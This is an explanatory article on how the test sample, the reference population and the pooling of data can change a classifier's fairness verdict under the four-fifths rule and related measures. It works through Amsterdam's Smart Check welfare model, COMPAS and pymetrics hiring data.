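# How the test sample can change a classifier's fairness verdict, and how regulators can decide

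## What a fairness test measures and what a regulator must decide

A classifier is a rule, usually a computer program fitted to past cases, that turns facts about a person into a decision, such as whether to interview them, lend them money or investigate them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. To test a classifier for discrimination, an auditor runs the finished program on a set of cases, called the test sample, and compares how it treats different groups, such as women and men. The result is a number that can change when the auditor uses a different test sample, even if the program stays the same.

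The City of Amsterdam had this problem in 2023 with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The model scored each application on 15 pieces of information, none of which stated the applicant's gender or ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home. Journalists obtained the code and had the city run tests on its own data, and Lighthouse Reports published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The first version wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality. After the city reweighted the training data to correct this, the difference almost disappeared in testing. But when the city used the reweighted model on every incoming application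 from June to August 2023, the model wrongly flagged applicants with Dutch nationality more often than those without it, and women 22% more often than men. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for its cause. The applicants were new, and the investigators' checks now had consequences, unlike those in the earlier round. The model also flagged too many people, which Lighthouse Reports attributes to a threshold that was too low, but it is harder to explain why the burden shifted from one group to the other. When the city later reran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier figures.

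A regulator that rules on such a system must either approve or forbid it. It would have had grounds to approve the reweighted model based on the test data and to forbid it based on the pilot data, even though the calculations were correct both times.

### Selection rates, gaps and impact ratios

Most classifiers compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. The hiring vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues analysed, scores applicants on how they play online games and recommends those who score above 0.5. In the usual notation, X is the information about a person that goes into the classifier, A is the person's group, and Ŷ is the decision, with Ŷ = 1 if the decision is favourable.

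A protected group consists of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Leaving that characteristic out of X does not keep it out of the decision. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the reason: many features that each correlate slightly with group membership can together predict it with high accuracy. Auditors therefore look at the decisions themselves, beginning with the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision:

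selection rate of group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

The right-hand side is the probability that a member of group a receives a favourable decision. The gap between two groups is the difference between their selection rates in percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group.

Suppose a classifier selects 90% of the men who apply for a job and 67% of the women. The gap is 23 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.67 / 0.90 = 0.74. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010; the 2024 edition keeps the same threshold). Four-fifths of 90% is 72%, so the women's 67% falls short. Bommasani and colleagues also require the difference to be statistically significant,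 meaning larger than chance would readily produce, before they count a position as showing adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, but the underlying statute remains in force, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

The gap between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates can lead to different verdicts on the same classifier. If a very selective employer takes 9% of men and 6.7% of women, the impact ratio is 0.74, but the gap is only 2.3 points. If a lenient employer takes 99% of men and 97% of women, the ratio is 0.98, which is close to equal, although the classifier rejects women three times as often as men. A tolerance, the largest gap or lowest ratio that a rule accepts, therefore means little unless the rule also states whether it limits the gap or the ratio and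 whether it counts selections or rejections.

### Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds

Equality of selection rates is the simplest standard of fairness. Its name is demographic parity, and a classifier satisfies it when, for any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

An employer that invites 30% of its male applicants to interview satisfies demographic parity if it also invites 30% of its female applicants. In practice, a rule allows some difference between the two rates by setting either a maximum gap or a minimum ratio. The four-fifths rule uses a minimum ratio of 0.8.

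Demographic parity takes no account of who was qualified. *Classification* illustrates this weakness with a company that selects people from two groups at the same rate, but carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, but it selects more unqualified people from the second group, and their later performance gives that group a bad record.

The other two measures bring in the outcome that the classifier is supposed to predict. Let Y = 1 mean that a person can do the job, or would repay the loan. The true positive rate is the share of such people who receive the favourable decision, and equal opportunity requires it to be the same in each group:

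P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

In hiring, a capable woman then has the same chance of an invitation as a capable man. Equalized odds adds a second condition, equal false positive rates, so that people who cannot do the job, or would not repay, also have the same chance of a favourable decision whatever their group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The table applies all of this to an invented lender with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

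| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Loans to those who would repay | 540 (90%) | 360 (90%) |
| Loans to those who would not repay | 80 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| Selection rate | 62% | 48% |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 87% | 75% |

The lender meets equalized odds exactly, and therefore also meets equal opportunity. It fails demographic parity by 14 percentage points, and its impact ratio of 0.77 is below four-fifths. It could raise the ratio above four-fifths by lending to 30% instead of 20% of the people in group b who would not repay. Group b's selection rate would rise to 54% and the ratio to 0.87. The lender would still meet equal opportunity but would no longer meet equalized odds, and all the extra loans would go to people who would not repay them.

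The "positive" class in such measures is sometimes the unwelcome one. A positive decision from Smart Check flagged an applicant for investigation, so equal opportunity for blameless applicants, who want to be left alone, means equal false positive rates. Any fault in Y also affects both outcome-based measures. Amsterdam took its labels from past investigations and admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so the data may record an applicant as rightly flagged only because a caseworker was prejudiced.

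### Conflicts between measures

In the lending example one set of data supports opposite verdicts, depending on the measure. The figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for the first version of the Amsterdam model have the same character:

- The model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.6% of Dutch applicants.
- Among people who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch.
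- Wrongly flagged people made up 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. The city chose this measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.
- Among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch.

The first three comparisons show non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage, while the last shows Dutch applicants at a disadvantage. The percentages imply that caseworkers had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data as worth investigating, compared with about 47% of the Dutch applicants. This difference in base rates produces the conflict between the comparisons.

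The algebra is short. Let p be the share of a group with Y = 1, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. The share of favourable decisions that turn out to be correct is

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Equalized odds requires two groups to have the same TPR and the same FPR. If their values of p differ, this share must then differ between them too, unless the TPR or FPR is zero. For the lender, the shares were 87% and 75%. *Classification* proves this result in general, and also that demographic parity and equalized odds cannot both hold when base rates differ and the classifier has any predictive value. These proofs rule out exact equality on both measures at once, but a more accurate classifier can still narrow both gaps together. They therefore do not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another.

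The best-known dispute over a risk score was partly a conflict between fairness measures. US courts have used a system called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica attacked its fairness, and the developer, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied other measures, including sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022) recounts the dispute and adds a separate problem, that a version of COMPAS that passed any one of these measures in Broward County, Florida, would likely fail the same measure on defendants from another state. The conflict between measures would persist even with perfect records on everyone, so someone has to choose among them. After that choice, there is still a problem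 of evidence, because the result on the chosen measure can change from sample to sample.

### The true gap, the estimate and the legal finding

Once an authority has chosen a fairness measure, it must also specify the reference population, which is the group of people the fairness claim is about, for instance all applicants for one job. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) writes the target of an audit as g_Q(f), where f is the deployed classifier, Q the population and g the fairness measure. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (2020) states that a classifier can be fair relative to one distribution of people and unfair relative to another. A claim that a classifier is fair is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population.

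For a given classifier, measure and reference population, there is one true fairness gap. An auditor normally can't observe it and has to estimate it from a test sample. If the classifier selects 6 of the 9 women in the sample and 9 of the 10 men, the estimated selection rates are 67% and 90%, and the estimated impact ratio is 0.74. Had it selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.86, which is above the four-fifths threshold instead of below it. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) calls a fairness gap "a random variable, not a fixed quantity". That is correct for the estimate, which varies from sample to sample, but not for the true gap, which is fixed.

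Even exact knowledge of the true gap would not by itself establish discrimination. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that harm a protected group, a plaintiff first shows that a selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the procedure by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A 23-point gap may therefore be lawful. *Classification* points out that a difference in acceptance rates may come from a decision maker's spite or from an inequality elsewhere in society, and the gap alone does not show which. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the same textbook, warns against treating a pass as a certificate that the system is fair.

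Four things can move the reported figure while the true gap for the intended population stays the same:

- Chance determines which people happen to fall into the test sample.
- The sample may come from a different population: if 600 of the 1,000 applicants in group b would repay, the lender's impact ratio rises from 0.77 to 1 with no change to its classifier.
- A developer or auditor may try several models or tests and report the one with the most favourable result.
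- Data may be missing, as in the pymetrics records, where about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups that Bommasani and colleagues studied.

These causes can occur together, and a large sample removes only the first. The pymetrics data cover about 4.2 million applications, and the pooled impact ratios for all four racial groups exceed 0.8. But when each position is treated as its own reference population, 10.62% of positions show adverse impact against Black applicants.

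A regulator must decide whether the true gap exceeds the tolerance, but it has only an estimate of that gap. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, leave the tolerance to the legal, ethical or practical context and distinguish two purposes of an audit. An authority that wants to certify a violation, perhaps to impose a penalty, should give priority to not reporting a violation when the true gap is acceptable. An authority that is screening many systems for closer inspection should worry more about missing violations. The same estimate can therefore justify an inquiry but not a fine. According to *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, existing methods that allow for uncertainty mostly stop at the statistical result, and none specifies how to choose between correcting the system, monitoring it, collecting more data and leaving it alone.

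## How chance in a finite sample changes the result

Chance is the easiest of the four causes to calculate. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares two firms that each hire 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The first firm has 100 applicants of each sex, and the second has 10 of each, so the second hires three men and two women. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would show adverse impact against men instead. The same change at the first firm would raise the ratio only to 0.72, which the rule would still flag as adverse impact against women.

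### The standard error of a gap

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring classifier on a random sample of 400 people from group A and 50 from group B. Let p_A and p_B be the true selection rates and n_A and n_B the numbers of people in the sample. Each decision counts as 1 if it is favourable and 0 if it is not, and the variance of such a quantity is p(1 − p). A group's selection rate in the sample is the average of n of these decisions. Averaging n independent values divides the variance by n, and the variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error, which measures how far the estimated gap typically lies from the true one:

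SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

If both true selection rates are 50%, this gives

SE = √( 0.25/400 + 0.25/50 ) = √( 0.000625 + 0.005 ) = 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. Group B makes up 11% of the sample but contributes 89% of the variance (0.005 out of 0.005625). If the auditor tests 4,000 people from group A instead of 400, the standard error falls only to 7.1 points. Another 50 people from group B would reduce it to 5.6. The total size of a test sample therefore tells a regulator little about its precision, which depends mostly on the smallest group in the comparison.

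Over many samples, the estimated gaps roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution around the true gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for gaps in selection rates and extends the result to equal opportunity and the impact ratio. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap. In the example, about 18% of samples would show a gap of more than 10 points in either direction, even if the classifier had no true gap.

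The formula assumes that the reference population is much larger than the sample. When an auditor tests n people out of a population of N, the variance should be multiplied by 1 − n/N. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) mentions this correction but omits it because it focuses on large populations. When a regulator holds complete records of last year's applicants, n equals N, and its figures for that year contain no sampling error. If the fairness claim also covers next year's applicants, last year's are only a sample, and the standard error applies again.

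### The smaller sample for equal opportunity

Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, so it uses only people who are truly qualified. If half of each group in the example is qualified, the usable sample falls to 200 people from group A and 25 from group B. With true positive rates of 50%, the standard error rises from 7.5 to 10.6 points. If only a fifth of group B is qualified, group B's rate depends on 10 people, and the standard error is 16 points.

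Singh and colleagues put this into a formula. The variance of a group's estimated true positive rate is TPR(1 − TPR) divided by the product of the number of people tested and the share of them who are qualified. The estimate is therefore less precise when fewer people in the group are qualified. A high true positive rate partly offsets this, because estimates of rates near 0% or 100% vary less. If both groups have a rate of 90%, with 200 qualified people in one and 25 in the other, the difference between their estimated rates has a standard error of 6.4 points. The precision of a false positive rate depends in the same way on the number of unqualified people. Equalized odds requires comparing both rates, each estimated from a different part of the sample.

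### Error rates of the four-fifths rule

Chance can lead the four-fifths rule to flag either group. Group B falls short when its rate in the sample is less than 0.8 times group A's, which means that the quantity

D = (rate of B) − 0.8 × (rate of A)

is negative. If both true rates are 50%, the true value of D is 0.10. Its standard error is √(0.005 + 0.64 × 0.000625) = 0.0735, so zero lies 1.36 standard errors below the true value. A normal distribution places 8.7% of estimates beyond that point. With the groups exchanged, the standard error is 0.0618 and the probability is 5.3%. The rule thus flags a classifier that treats the groups identically about 14.0% of the time. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 13.7%, so the normal approximation is good enough here.

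The opposite error, passing a classifier that should fail, is more common. If the true rates are 50% and 38%, the true impact ratio is 0.76 and the classifier should fail. The true value of D is −0.02, but the standard error of its estimate is 0.0715, so the classifier passes in about 39% of samples. The table gives the same calculation for other true rates and for a sample ten times as large.

| True rates, A and B | True impact ratio | Flagged with 400 and 50 people | Flagged with 4,000 and 500 people |
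|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 14% | almost never |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 26% | 2% |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 61% | 81% |
| 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 93% | almost always |

If a classifier's true ratio is exactly at the 0.8 threshold, it is about as likely to pass as to fail, whatever the sample size. More data narrow the range of true ratios for which errors are common, but a classifier close enough to the threshold can still pass one test and fail the next.

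Statisticians noticed these error rates soon after US agencies adopted the rule in 1978. Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated them for two and three groups and found that both kinds of error could be large. Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated exact probabilities for an employer that fixes the number of places in advance. A later review, *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), summarizes this work as showing that the rule tends to produce false positives more than the conventional 5% of the time, without greatly reducing false negatives.

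Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers that select in two stages, such as a test followed by an interview. In their first study, the majority and minority applicants came from populations with identical scores, so every violation of the rule was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, false alarms occurred in 10% to 35% of cases at selection rates of 30% or 10%. A simpler one-stage calculation gives a similar result. With 24 minority applicants and a selection rate of 10%, the employer would hire 2.4 of them on average. The employer violates the rule if it hires one or none of them, which happens about 29% of the time.

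In a second study, Roth and colleagues gave the groups realistic differences in average scores. Employers that used a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview broke the rule about 75% of the time. That figure mostly reflects the score differences, so it does not measure false alarms.

One remedy is to fail a classifier only if the ratio is low and the difference is statistically significant. Roth and colleagues found that this markedly reduced false alarms in samples of moderate size. In the 400/50 example, adding a significance test at the 5% level lowers the false alarm rate from 14% to about 5%. But it also raises the chance of passing a classifier that should fail, from 39% to about 62% when the true rates are 50% and 38%. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several significance tests and concluded that they are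 of limited value with small samples because they have little power to detect real disparities. With 50 people in the smaller group, a regulator can choose which error to make more often but cannot make both rare.

### The upward bias of absolute gaps

Fairness reports often give the size of a gap without its direction, which makes the average estimate too large. If the true gap is zero, positive and negative errors cancel out across samples, but once the auditor drops the sign, every error counts as unfairness. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the average absolute gap is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. In the 400/50 example, an equal classifier therefore shows an average absolute gap of 6 percentage points. Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher has a similar effect, so the average impact ratio is about 0.89 although the true ratio is 1.

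The bias is greatest for the fairest classifiers and shrinks as the true gap grows relative to the standard error, because fewer estimates then fall on the wrong side of zero. If the true rates are 50% and 38%, the estimated absolute gap averages 12.3 points, slightly above the true gap of 12.

Comparing many groups makes it worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarise differences among several groups in a single number, such as the difference between the highest and lowest rates. For the variance between groups, they derived the bias exactly:

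average estimated variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' rates

They then simulated all six summaries, dividing 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups. Every summary was too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups, because each group had fewer members.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a verdict. If a classifier has a true selection rate of 80% for each of 100 groups, and the sample contains 50 people from each group, each estimated rate has a standard error of 5.7 points. By chance alone, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 28 points on average, and the ratio between them will be about 0.7. The classifier would usually fail the four-fifths rule even though it has the same true selection rate for every group. Chance can also distort comparisons between characteristics. Lum and colleagues describe an auditor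 checking a model across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If people are spread evenly across the groups, the languages will tend to show the greater disparity even when the true variation is the same.

Resampling the data does not remove this bias and can add to it. In the usual technique, the bootstrap, the auditor draws new samples from the existing one, with replacement, to see how much the result varies. Each new sample contains the chance variation of the original plus more from the redrawing. In one simulation with 100 equally treated groups, Lum and colleagues computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. None of the 1,000 intervals contained the true value, zero. Subtracting only the original sample's chance variation did not help, but when they also subtracted the variation from redrawing, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

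Lum and colleagues applied the double correction to a model that predicts from 1994 US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Before the correction, true positive rates appeared to differ clearly by race and by age. The corrected results were compatible with no difference, but also with some difference, since the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

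### Resampled test sets for COMPAS and German credit

*Robustness of Fairness* (Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty, 2021) measures how much a fairness score changes when only the test sample changes. It uses two standard datasets. The COMPAS data cover 6,150 Black and white defendants, and the model predicts who will reoffend within two years. The South German Credit data cover 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, and the protected group is borrowers aged 25 or under. For each dataset, the researchers trained twelve models using forms of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about a person into a probability. The models differed in whether they used race or age as an input, whether they included a penalty on complexity, and whether the researchers adjusted the predictions afterwards to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds.

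The researchers then kept the models fixed and drew 800 bootstrap test sets, each as large as the original, from the records they had held back from training (1,150 defendants and 400 loans). On every set they computed the model's accuracy and a fairness score, which equals 100% minus the absolute gap in true positive rates. The table gives results for models without the complexity penalty. Its standard deviations, in percentage points, are the square roots of the variances that Kamp and colleagues report.

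| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Mean fairness score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, without race | 62.2% | 1.5 | 78.3% | 4.5 |
| COMPAS, with race | 62.7% | 1.4 | 61.5% | 4.5 |
| COMPAS, without race, adjusted for equal opportunity | 58.7% | 1.5 | 96.5% | 2.5 |
| Credit, without age | 77.4% | 2.1 | 89.0% | 5.9 |
| Credit, without age, adjusted for equal opportunity | 75.8% | 2.1 | 92.0% | 5.3 |

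For the first COMPAS model, the variance was 2.17 for accuracy and 20.64 for fairness, so the standard deviation of fairness was about three times that of accuracy. A fairness score of 78% means a gap of 22 points, and with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, most test sets would put that gap between 13 and 31 points. The model would almost always fail a tolerance of 10 points, but whether it met a tolerance of 20 points could depend on the test set.

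Kamp and colleagues conclude that the fairness measure is less robust than accuracy. Most of the difference comes from how many people each measure uses. Accuracy uses all 1,150 defendants, while the fairness measure uses only those who reoffended, roughly half, and splits them by race. Even if that half were divided evenly between the two groups, with true positive rates near 50%, the gap between those rates would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, close to the 4.5 in the experiment. Accuracy would also be unstable if it were calculated from equally few people.

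The adjustment for equal opportunity raised the first COMPAS model's mean fairness score from 78% to 97% and lowered its accuracy from 62% to 59%. The variance of the fairness score fell from 20.6 to 6.4, mostly because the score takes the absolute value of the gap rather than because the estimate became more stable. If the true gap fell to zero and the estimate stayed as noisy as before, ignoring the sign would by itself give a mean score of 96.4% and a variance of 7.5, close to the reported figures. On the credit data, the adjusted model still had an average gap of 8 points, so the measured gap would have changed sign in fewer test sets, and the variance fell only from 35.4 to 27.7.

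Adjusting the COMPAS models that had race as an input made them fairer but left them with little useful predictive power. They were right about 56% to 57% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 53% of the time. In most of the test sets, the remaining gap still disadvantaged the protected group. This is weaker evidence of a systematic pattern than 800 independent test sets would provide, because all the sets for a given dataset were drawn from the same held-back records and shared any imbalance in them.

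More recently, Ferrara and colleagues found a similar effect in the same COMPAS data. They randomly split the data into training and test sets 20 times and applied a fixed tolerance of 10 percentage points to the gap in selection rates. For one small subgroup, the gap exceeded the tolerance in about half of the splits. Because they retrained the model each time, their result combines the effects of the test sample and the training data, which Kamp and colleagues had separated.

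### Sample sizes for fairness audits

An auditor can calculate in advance how many people a test needs. The calculation requires three choices: the size of gap the audit should be able to detect, the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and the power, which is the probability of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. By convention, the risk is 5% and the power is 80%.

With a 5% risk in a two-sided test, an estimated gap counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of samples to pass that mark, the true gap must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true gap therefore has to be 2.80 times the standard error. Solving for the number of people in each of two equal groups gives

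n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (true gap − tolerance)²

To detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 45% with a tolerance of zero, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,560 people per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample. A tolerance above zero also increases it. If the rule accepts gaps of up to 3 points, the auditor needs about 9,800 people per group to detect a true gap of 5 points, because only the 2 points above the tolerance count against the classifier.

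A sample of 400 people from group A and 50 from group B is far too small for this. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 20 points, such as 50% against 30%. Adding people from group A would not solve the problem, because even with an unlimited number of them, the auditor would need about 780 people from group B to detect 50% against 45%.

Singh and colleagues show how to divide a sample between groups so that an audit needs the fewest people. Each group's share should be proportional to the standard deviation of its individual results, which for selection rates usually means nearly equal numbers. Their example is a model that predicts income from US survey data and selects 34.8% of Black people and 44.0% of white people. With the best division, an audit needs 855 people to detect this gap. Black people made up only 7% of the data, so an auditor who sampled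 at random from the whole population would need about 3,400.

The choice of measure affects the number of people needed as much as the division does. On the same model, an audit of true positive rates needs 1,379 people, although the gap to detect is larger (11 points instead of 9). For negative predictive value, the share of unfavourable predictions that turn out to be correct, the formula gives 846,671 people, because the two groups differed by only 0.3 points. Singh and colleagues took these gaps from the model's own test data to illustrate the method. A regulator would do better to start from the smallest gap it would act on, since few would spend money to detect a difference of 0.3 points.

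Some groups do not have the required number of people. Ferrara and colleagues calculated the smallest group size at which any result could count as significant. If a classifier rejects 90% of everyone, their test cannot find discrimination against a group with fewer than 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. In a group of 35, everyone would be rejected by chance about 2.5% of the time, which is rare enough to count as significant. If the classifier rejects half of everyone, the test finds discrimination against a group of 10 only if at least nine are rejected. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out the same limits. They most affect groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as older Asian women, because each added characteristic divides the sample again.

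One older remedy multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that noisy results from small groups count for less. Ferrara and colleagues object that this also hides real discrimination. In the 400/50 example, a true gap of 12 points for group B would shrink to 1.3. Their alternative replaces the fixed tolerance with a test of whether the gap is zero. But in a very large group, that test detects almost any gap, including gaps too small for a regulator to care about.

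## How the population and the pooling of data change the result

A larger test sample reduces the effect of chance on a fairness result, but it does not help if the auditor has tested the wrong people. An auditor who knew a classifier's decision on every applicant in two cities would have no sampling error, but could still find a large gap between groups in one city and none in the other.

### The selection rate as a weighted average

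Suppose a hiring classifier selects 80% of applicants who have experience and 20% of those who don't, and these rates are the same for men and women. In a city where half of the male and half of the female applicants have experience, it selects 50% of each group. In another city, 70% of the men and 40% of the women have experience, so it selects 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of the men and 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of the women. The gap is 18 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.71, so the classifier fails the four-fifths rule. If 70% of the women and 40% of the men had experience, it would fail the rule for disadvantaging men.

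The calculation works for any division of a group into subgroups. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of group a that belong to each subgroup, and s₁, s₂ and so on the selection rates within them. Then

selection rate of group a = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

The classifier determines the rates and the population determines the weights. If the subgroups are so narrow that everyone in one of them has the same information X, a classifier that does not use group membership treats them all alike. Each rate s is then the same for every group and in every city, and the gap between groups a and b is

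gap = s₁(w₁ᵃ − w₁ᵇ) + s₂(w₂ᵃ − w₂ᵇ) + … + sₖ(wₖᵃ − wₖᵇ)

Such a classifier has a gap only relative to a particular population, because every term in the gap contains a difference in weights. This does not excuse the employer, because if experience is irrelevant to the job, the employer's choice of rule turns a difference in experience into a difference in job offers. With broader subgroups, the rates within each subgroup can also differ between men and women, since experienced women may differ from experienced men in other information that the classifier uses.

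A group's share of all applicants does not appear in the formula. Women's selection rate depends only on which women apply, whether women make up 10% or 50% of the applicants. Adding more women drawn from the same population to a test sample makes the estimate of that rate more precise but does not change the rate being estimated.

Measures based on outcomes depend on the population in the same way. A true positive rate is an average over people with Y = 1, so it changes with the mix of people in that class. Suppose that software for reading medical scans finds 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. At a hospital where half of the tumours in each group are large, it finds 77.5% in both groups. At another hospital, one group attends regular screening, so only 40% of its tumours are large when scanned, compared with 80% in the other group. There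 the software finds 74% of the tumours in the screened group and 88% in the other. Because of this 14-point gap, it fails equal opportunity, even if cancer is equally common in both groups.

### Pooled jobs and Simpson's paradox

Pooling means combining cases from several jobs, places or periods before calculating the rates. It can hide a gap when disparities in opposite directions cancel out, as in this invented example:

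| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled data show perfect demographic parity. But the classifier selects Black applicants for job 2 at half the rate of white applicants, and selects white applicants for job 1 at two-thirds the rate of Black applicants. Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. The higher selection rate for Black applicants in job 1 does not help those rejected for job 2.

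Pooling can also create a gap, or reverse one, when the groups apply for different jobs. In the next example, job 1 is easier to get, and most of the white applicants apply for it:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Job 2 | 32 of 160 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Both jobs pooled | 56 of 200 (28%) | 86 of 200 (43%) |

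Black applicants have the higher selection rate in each job, yet their pooled impact ratio is 0.65. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 80% of the Black applicants applied for the job that most applicants don't get.

An auditor can divide the pooled gap into a part that arises within the jobs and a part that arises from where people apply:

- The within-job part multiplies the gap in each job by the average of the two groups' shares applying for it. Here each average is 50%, so this part is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = +7.5 points in favour of Black applicants.
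- The application part multiplies the difference in those shares by the average selection rate in the job. It comes to −0.6 × 55 + 0.6 × 17.5 = −22.5 points.

Together they give the pooled gap of −15 points. The within-job part removes the distortion caused by where people apply, but it is still an average over jobs. In the example where both pooled rates were 40%, this average is zero, so it hides the disparities just as the pooled rates do.

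The figure an auditor needs depends on the decision they are examining. If people choose their jobs freely and the classifier only screens them, the comparison within each job describes what the classifier does. If the employer also steers Black applicants towards job 2, the pooled gap includes a disadvantage that comparisons within each job would miss.

### One hiring vendor by position

The largest real example is Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics, which covers 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. To build a model, pymetrics compared the game results of at least 50 people already in the role with those of random players from its database, so the employer influenced the model mainly through its choice of employees.

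When the researchers pooled all the applications, they found no adverse impact. They then examined each position separately, because US enforcement guidelines call for assessing selection job by job. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race and applied both the four-fifths rule and a significance test to the rest.

Testing hundreds of positions produces false alarms even if each test is sound. If the classifier treated Black applicants and a comparison group identically in 772 positions, about 19 positions would still show a significant difference disadvantaging Black applicants. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which uses each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups' true rates were equal. The method ranks the m tests from smallest p-value to largest, finds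 the last rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. On average, at most 5% of the differences counted as significant should then be due to chance.

The table shows the results for the four racial groups. The pooled ratios follow from the selection rates in the paper.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
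|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.8% |

The 10.62% of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants is therefore a share of the 772 positions analysed (82 positions), not of all 1,746. Those 82 positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, and the 47 with adverse impact against Asian applicants received about 115,000 from Asian applicants. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position.

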